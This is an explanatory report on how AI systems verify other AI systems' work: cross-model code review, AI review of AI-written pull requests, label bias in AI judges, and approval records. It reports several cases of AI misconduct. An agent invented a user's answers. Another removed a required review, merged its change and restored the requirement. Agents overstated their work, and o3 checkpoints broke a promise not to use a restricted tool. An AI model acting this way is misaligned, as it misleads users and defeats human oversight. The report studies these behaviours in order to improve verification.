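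### A second model on the same change

Every reviewer in Anthropic's account is Claude, and paddo objects that five copies of Claude share the same blind spots. In paddo's own projects, Claude reviews a change first, then Codex, Grok or Gemini reviews it, and Claude checks each new finding against the code.

The logs from September 20 to October 27, 2026, contain 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. Of these, 45 found at least one bug that Claude confirmed, and 29 found a serious one. One bug, which Codex and Grok each found separately, counted a refund twice after a payment request timed out. Another let a user read other users' files.

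Some of the 51 reviews cover the same change, so the 29 that found a serious bug may overstate the miss rate. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some code also changed between the two reviews, so Claude's first review can't have missed all of these bugs. Claude's reviews ran at medium effort, and a small model extracted the counts, which paddo only spot-checked. Nobody judged the findings blind, and the sample consists of changes that one developer happened to have reviewed twice.

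The most useful comparison, a second review by Claude, is missing. Any second review may find something the first one missed, as the fifty rounds at Anthropic suggest. Without that comparison, the logs can't show how much of the benefit came from using a different model and how much from reviewing the code a second time.

Other trials by paddo suggest that some blind spots persist. When models attempted real changes from an existing project, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any developer succeeded. These trials measured coding rather than reviewing, but their results are consistent with the controlled experiments in which models gained more from checking other model families' work than their own.

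Claude judged about a quarter of the second models' findings to be wrong, so someone has to sort them. Using Claude for this saves time, but it may reject a correct finding for the same reason it missed the bug. A person could check a sample of the rejected findings to see how often this happens.

The logs are a good reason to try a second model, but they don't reliably show how often it would help. To estimate that, a team could have Claude review the same unchanged code twice and another model review it once, then have people judge the findings without knowing their source.

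### Products that review their own pull requests

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to April 2026 for signatures that AI products leave, such as a line crediting Claude or a vendor-controlled account. They found 2.83 million agent-written pull requests. An AI product had visibly reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%.

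The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269 (4,773 had both kinds of review). Same-product cases grew from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 by the third, and cross-product cases grew from 57 to 25,492.

Among pull requests that received a review, GitHub's Copilot reviewed 96% of those it wrote, Codex 54% and Claude Code under 1%. These shares probably depend more on which reviewer is built in or already active in a project than on anyone's decision about whether the reviewer should be independent of the author.

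Four products reviewed enough code of both kinds for a comparison of how much they commented.

| Reviewer | Comments per pull request by the same product | Comments per pull request by other products |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2.35 | 1.49 |
| Devin | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Amazon Q | 8.08 | 4.94 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Three of the four products commented more on their own work, by 58% to 65% on average. One might expect fewer comments if they approved it without scrutiny, but a few pull requests with very many comments produced most of the difference, and typical pull requests differed little.

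The dataset doesn't record the faults in each change, so it can't be used to determine which kind of review catches more of them. A reviewer that leaves eight comments but misses the one serious bug does worse than one that leaves a single comment about it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also didn't match the two groups by size, programming language or project, so the products may have reviewed larger or messier changes.

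Different products can also run on the same model, and one product can offer several models. Public records rarely identify the model, so some of the cross-product reviews may be self-verification. The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts what paddo saw. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the author's model, a related model or an independent one.

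### How often agents oversell their work

A reviewer often reads an agent's own description of a change. At Anthropic, for instance, the reviewer compares the code with the intent stated in the pull request, according to @IT. If the receipt agent described its goal as updating eight calls, its work would match that description.

In August 2026, researchers published an analysis of 8,600 coding agent transcripts. Some came from the researchers' own use of agents, and the rest came from *SWE-chat*, a collection of open-source developers' sessions in public repositories. The researchers used Claude Opus 5 to check the transcripts for overselling, meaning statements that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supported.

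The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. A case was severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production. In one session, a tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented the user's choices and saved them in a file of decisions that other agents were supposed to follow. A reviewer that compared later code with that file could approve work the user never asked for.

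This rate is far below the 37% of reports in which Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim. The two figures are compatible because the 37% includes any report with such a claim, however minor.

The judge also found severe attempts to weaken or avoid review in about 2% of sessions. One agent removed the requirement for an approving review, merged its change and then restored the requirement. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit rules about review. Many other sessions had no review for an agent to avoid, so the rate would probably be different in a company that requires review.

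The judge is itself a verifier with an unknown false acceptance rate. The researchers revised its instructions after reading samples of its verdicts, and had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against the cases it had marked as severe. Both steps mainly remove false accusations. The researchers also told the judge to mark a case as severe only on strong evidence, so the true rate of severe overselling could well be higher than 1.8%.

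Omissions were again the hardest to detect, because noticing that an agent had never started a required review meant checking the whole transcript. The judge also had no access to the full codebase, so it sometimes couldn't assess how much a skipped test mattered. The researchers decided not to measure laziness because they could rarely prove that an agent had neglected a task.

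## Studies of disclosing who did the work and who checked it

Public records of code review rarely identify the reviewing model, so when an approval turns out to be wrong, people often can't tell which other approvals came from the same verifier. Naming the verifier to the people who rely on it would help, but people can easily confuse this with two other disclosures that have different effects.

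| Who receives the information | What they learn | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier | Who did the work | The verdict, and so both error rates |
| The generator | Who or what will judge the work | The work, and so the base rate and the kinds of fault |
| People who rely on the approval | Which model gave it | What they do after the approval |

### Telling the verifier who did the work

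In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the work the same and varied only its label to test whether the label alone changes a verdict. They used ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a character, from a list of 200. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. Every ingredient was a fixed sentence, so a model couldn't recognize its own selections by their writing style.

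Without labels, seven of the ten models scored their own selections higher on average. Much of this preference reflected real quality. Kimi K2.6 favored itself the most, but nearly every other model also rated Kimi K2.6's selections highly. The preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores.

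They then paired selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one from the judge itself and one from another model. The judge scored both again, sometimes with a true label and sometimes with a false one.

| Who really made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Labeling work as the judge's "own" or "another" model's moved the average score by about 0.4 points, while the true source made almost no difference. If a system approved anything above 4.7, the label alone would determine whether the average selection passed. Compared with no label, six judges raised their scores for work labeled "your own" and lowered them for work labeled as "another" model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for their "own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for others'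 work.

In a second test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1. Neither test had right answers, so the label's effect on verdicts about whether code works could be different.

Labeling work with a real model's name adds the effect of that model's reputation. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni et al., 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote blog posts on the same ten subjects and then voted for the best post on each. Claude voted for its own posts 47% of the time without labels, 60% with correct labels, and 18% when the same posts were labeled as Gemini's. Gemini voted for its own 45% of the time without labels and only 11% with correct ones. Scores for individual qualities, such as coherence, changed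 by at most 12 percentage points. Ten subjects are too few for precise estimates, but Gemini's result shows that a model doesn't always favor work labeled as its own.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, also found that models can agree less with a statement when told it is their own. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on political, social and health topics, under ten descriptions of the author. When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of judge and writer. When told that they had written the statement themselves, three of the four models agreed slightly less.

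Nationality had a larger effect on some topics. DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with a statement in favor of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Rating agreement with a political statement is very different from checking whether an agent finished its work, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in code review.

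Judgments of factual work may be less sensitive to names. In *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had seven models score answers to 58 questions with and without the answering model's name. The name made little difference on factual questions and seemed to matter more on some political ones. But the study made many comparisons with few questions. Across its two broad categories, scores differed significantly at the 5% level for only 3 of 36 pairings of judge and author, and chance alone would produce about two.

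For code and commands, where the work appears in the conversation may matter more than a statement about who wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. Models more often failed to report a risky or incorrect action when it appeared earlier in the conversation as their own message than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Stating that the action came from the same model did not by itself make them more lenient.

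This differs from what Chae and colleagues found, perhaps because a label affects judgments of risk or correctness less than judgments of taste. Khullar and colleagues also warn that developers often test verifiers on fixed examples. Such tests can make a verifier look more reliable than it will be when it checks its own work in the same conversation.

### What a verifier's explanation reveals about labels

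A verifier's stated reasons may not reveal that a label influenced its decision. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested this with six older models acting as judges, which chose the better of two texts and explained their choice. In one test, labels attributed one story to a human and the other to a language model. Swapping the labels changed the first story's win rate by 7 to 45 percentage points, depending on the judge, but no judge mentioned the author in more than 1.5% of its explanations.

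A model's mention of a label isn't good evidence that the label influenced its verdict either. When the labels gave the writer's ethnicity, Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 46% of its explanations of factual answers, although swapping them hardly changed its choices. A team can learn more by swapping the labels and counting how many verdicts change.

### Hiding the author from the verifier

The simplest precaution is to leave the author's name out of the prompt and run the check in a new conversation. In code review, that includes removing the lines that many coding agents automatically add to credit an AI product.

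The generator's name is useful information. If one generator produces bad work 5% of the time and another 20%, a careful reviewer should be more suspicious of the second. But a team can use those base rates without telling the verifier which generator did the work, either by calculating the residual risk after the verdict or by sending the weaker generator's work for a second check. If the verifier receives the name, nobody controls how much the generator's reputation affects the verdict, or whether that reputation is accurate.

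A verifier may still recognize who wrote an answer when the author's name is withheld. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied judges that preferred their own wrong answers to other models' right ones. Changing superficial features such as word choice reduced this preference. Removing more of the style brought it back, because the judges could still recognize their own answers by the opinions in them.

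Hiding the author also does nothing about the mistakes that a generator and verifier from the same family tend to share.

Outsiders may want proof that a check was blind, for example when a company publishes scores for its own model. Pardasani and Singh propose that the judge first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its score. The model that wrote the answer then reveals its identity, the judge reveals the score, and anyone can confirm that the score matches the fingerprint. This stops the judge from changing its score after learning which model wrote the answer, but the judge could still recognize the author beforehand. Pardasani and Singh record the steps on a blockchain, but for checks within one company, a log of exactly what the verifier received would usually be enough.

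### Telling the generator who will judge

A generator that has information about its judge may change the work it submits. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, though neither simply gives a generator the name of its verifier.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models act on what they expect a grader to reward. A grader here is any process that scores or monitors a model's output. In ordinary use, satisfying the grader and doing what the developer wants usually lead to the same behavior, so observing the model doesn't show which one it is pursuing.

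Researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. If the copies' behavior then differs in the direction of what each was told the grader rewards, the model is sensitive to its expectations about the grader.

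*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish. The paper gives results for an early and a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For the late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%.

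Before this extra training, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after training on the documents that favored completion. Most of the difference therefore came from the documents that favored honesty, which made the model keep its promise far more often. A generator's expectations of its judge can evidently improve its behavior as well as worsen it, but honesty that depends on those expectations may not last when the model expects no check.

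The researchers also tested harmless matters of coding style. During training, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, while their response to other authorities changed much less.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so released models may respond less strongly. The models also learned from the documents what the grader rewards, not which model the grader is. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may treat such a statement as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and followed the user's preference instead. Naming the verifier in a prompt could therefore have little effect, or a different one.

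*When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) examined what happens when an agent's score depends on a check of its explanations. The agent designed machine-learning systems and explained its choices, for example by saying that a certain piece of data was important. The verifier was a mechanical procedure that changed the choice being explained, reran the system and measured whether its performance fell.

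In the original setup, the check counted for so little of the agent's score that it hardly affected the search for a better design. Lee and colleagues then raised its weight more than a hundredfold to see whether the agent would start using one particular method of improving its score without giving better reasons. The agent didn't use this method, although it could on four of the six datasets when instructed to.

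This null result is weak evidence that the check is robust. Lee and colleagues call the result "largely structural" because the agent's feedback omitted information it would have needed and each run was short. They used one generator and three runs per setting, and their tests for each dataset could detect only strong trends. The agent may also have needed more attempts.

When the agent could consult the check before submitting its work, the share of tested claims that passed on a credit-scoring dataset rose from 40% to 50%, but a separate measurement on unseen data suggested that the explanations had become less faithful. Part of that decline may come from how the procedure scores small systems. The results on the other datasets were less clear.

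A generator needs the criteria for finished work, but it rarely needs the verifier's identity. Withholding that identity offers limited protection, since product documentation may reveal it. It is safer to measure the verifier's error rates on work from the same generator under the same conditions, and to keep some audits that the generator can't access. An error rate measured before the generator had access to the check may no longer apply afterward.

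### Telling people which model gave the approval

Naming the verifier after it has returned its verdict can change what people do next, but not the verifier's error rate. Suppose verifier A approved 600 pieces of work and verifier B approved 400. Both received work with a base rate of 10%, and both accept 95% of good work, but B has a much higher false acceptance rate.

| Verifier | Approvals | False acceptance rate | Residual risk | Expected bad items |
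|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 10% | 1.2% | 7 |
| B | 400 | 50% | 5.5% | 22 |

The 1,000 approvals contain about 29 bad items. A team that knows which verifier gave each approval can recheck B's 400, which include about three quarters of the bad items. A random 400 would include only about 12, and the team would have to recheck about 760 at random to cover as many as B's 400 do.

A second review can cover a bad item and still miss it. If the team runs B again, B may approve most of the same bad work for the same reasons. If the team knows that B gave the approvals, it can choose a second reviewer that tends to catch what B misses.

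Knowing only which verifier approved the work can lead the team to suspect the wrong approvals if the two verifiers received different work. If only 2% of the work sent to B had been bad, B's 400 approvals would contain about 4 bad items, fewer than A's 600 approvals contain. The team also needs to know which generator did the work and what kind of task it was.

Recording the verifier version with each approval is also useful later. If a team discovers that one version overlooked missing calls in code changes, it can reopen the approvals from that version. Without the record, it has to recheck every approval or accept an unknown risk.

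### What an approval record should contain

A name alone is rarely enough to apply a measured error rate, because the same model can perform very differently with other instructions, more reasoning or better evidence. For the receipt job, a useful record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Work judged | The exact version of the code, with eight edited calls |
| Generator | The agent's model and version |
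| Verifier | The model and its dated version |
| Reasoning setting | Low |
| Instructions | The saved version of the review prompt |
| Evidence seen | The request, the agent's report and the diff, without the repository |
| Checks run | The existing tests, which passed |
| Verdict | Approved, with the date |

In this case, the most important entry is the evidence the verifier saw, because a reader can tell from it that the verifier couldn't have found the four neglected calls.

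The version matters because developers change the model behind a product name, as Anthropic did with auto mode's default verifier. Specifications can change too. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) describes Ox Alpha, a model that appeared anonymously in August 2026 and could take in 1,048,576 tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text). Its developer later revealed it as GLM-5.3-Flash, and the production version could take in 1,310,720.

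A record should take the model's identity from the provider's system, because asking the model is unreliable. According to Xi, users tried about 300 times to make Ox Alpha identify itself and got no credible answer, and some copies of models from the same family have called themselves Claude.

The stated identity of a model can be wrong when a reseller provides it. Xi cites an audit of third-party services that advertised well-known models, in which 45.83% of identity checks failed. The figure doesn't apply to models bought directly from their developers.

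Xi's own method relies on technical signs that are hard to fake. One test sends the same texts to two models and compares the reported token counts. If the models split text in the same way, the difference between the counts should stay constant across texts of different lengths. With short texts alone, three unrelated models seemed to match Ox Alpha, but longer texts ruled out all three. The full method pointed to the GLM-5.3 line three days before the official announcement, but not to the exact variant. Such tests can show that a service is running the wrong family of model, but they can't confirm every detail in an approval record.

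### Proposals for signed receipts

Anyone who can edit an approval record can falsify it. Two 2026 proposals use cryptographic signatures to make changes detectable. Both are internet drafts, not standards. An internet draft is a working document that individuals can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. It expires after at most six months unless its author updates it.

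Krausz (2026), in *The verification.\* Constraint Family*, proposes a receipt for factual claims that an agent checks before it acts. The receipt contains the verdict, a confidence score and the result of any attempt to challenge the claim. It also identifies a fixed set of rules for turning these into a decision to act or halt. Anyone who receives it can reapply the rules to confirm the decision. If the receipt is missing, expired or invalid, the agent must halt.

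A verdict with a valid signature can still be wrong. The draft's example implementation scores 57.6% on a benchmark of real-world claims, so many of its signed verdicts would be mistaken. The draft also makes the field that identifies the verifier's method optional. A valid receipt could therefore omit information that a reader needs to apply a measured error rate.

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) describes a receipt that lists the actions a user allows an agent to take. The user signs it before the agent starts. The receipt can also include a cryptographic measurement of the model's identity, version, instructions and settings. If someone replaces the model, the measurement no longer matches and the agent can't continue. If the provider updates the model, the user has to give permission again.

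Nelson's draft, which expired on November 22, 2026, covers the model that does the work. The same idea could help with verifiers, because it would reveal when a model's version had changed but its name had not. But a customer who uses a model over the internet can't inspect it directly, so measuring it would still depend on the provider or on trusted hardware.

### Whether a "verified" label lowers scrutiny

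People may check less carefully when they know someone has already checked. Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied a related case in *Verified, not generated*, set in a first-year economics course at a British university. A lecturer used AI to produce podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions. A graduate teaching assistant compared everything with the course materials and corrected it before release. Students saw the teaching assistant's name and the label "AI-generated and academically verified".

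After the exam, a research assistant collected accounts from 36 students. Many had been suspicious of AI material and said the label gave them a reason to use it. One student said verification "made me more critical, not less", because it freed them to ask deeper questions. Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label encouraged students to engage with the material without stopping them from questioning it.

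Some accounts suggest that students did become less watchful for errors after learning about the check. One student had been listening for mistakes and then relaxed. Another stopped worrying about invented facts and concentrated on understanding. That is sensible if the check was thorough, but it makes students less likely to notice any error the assistant missed.

In the study, access to the material was associated with an advantage of 2.34 marks out of 50. The study didn't compare labeled with unlabeled material, so it can't separate the effect of the label from that of the extra material. It also didn't plant errors, so it can't show how many mistakes students would have caught with or without the label.

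The students also knew the assistant from class, and several said they trusted the person rather than the AI, so they might respond differently to a model's name. Other language models can be much more trusting. In Hu's experiment, most of the verifiers approved nearly every risky request when it came with a note that someone had verified its authorization.

Dang and Nguyen warn that a busy team could keep labeling materials as checked after its checks had become superficial. Preparing and checking the materials took only about 30 minutes a week, but checking time grows with the amount of material, while generating more takes almost no effort. They recommend recording who checked what, and when. A label such as "checked against the slides on October 3" also gives readers less reason than "verified" to assume that someone checked everything.

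The same concern applies to the 1,000 approvals by verifiers A and B. If readers would notice 30% of the 29 bad items when they knew nothing about the verifier, but only 10% when each approval carried a reassuring label, they would miss about six more bad items with the label. The disclosure would still help overall if it also led the team to recheck B's approvals and catch half of the 22 bad ones, but it would do harm if nobody acted on it.

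Neither the course study nor the author-label experiments compared people who knew which model had approved the work with people who didn't. A direct trial could give reviewers the same approved work, including known faults, and vary only what they are told about the verifier. It should measure how many faults they find and how long they take, since reviewers may report that a label made them more careful even when they find fewer faults.
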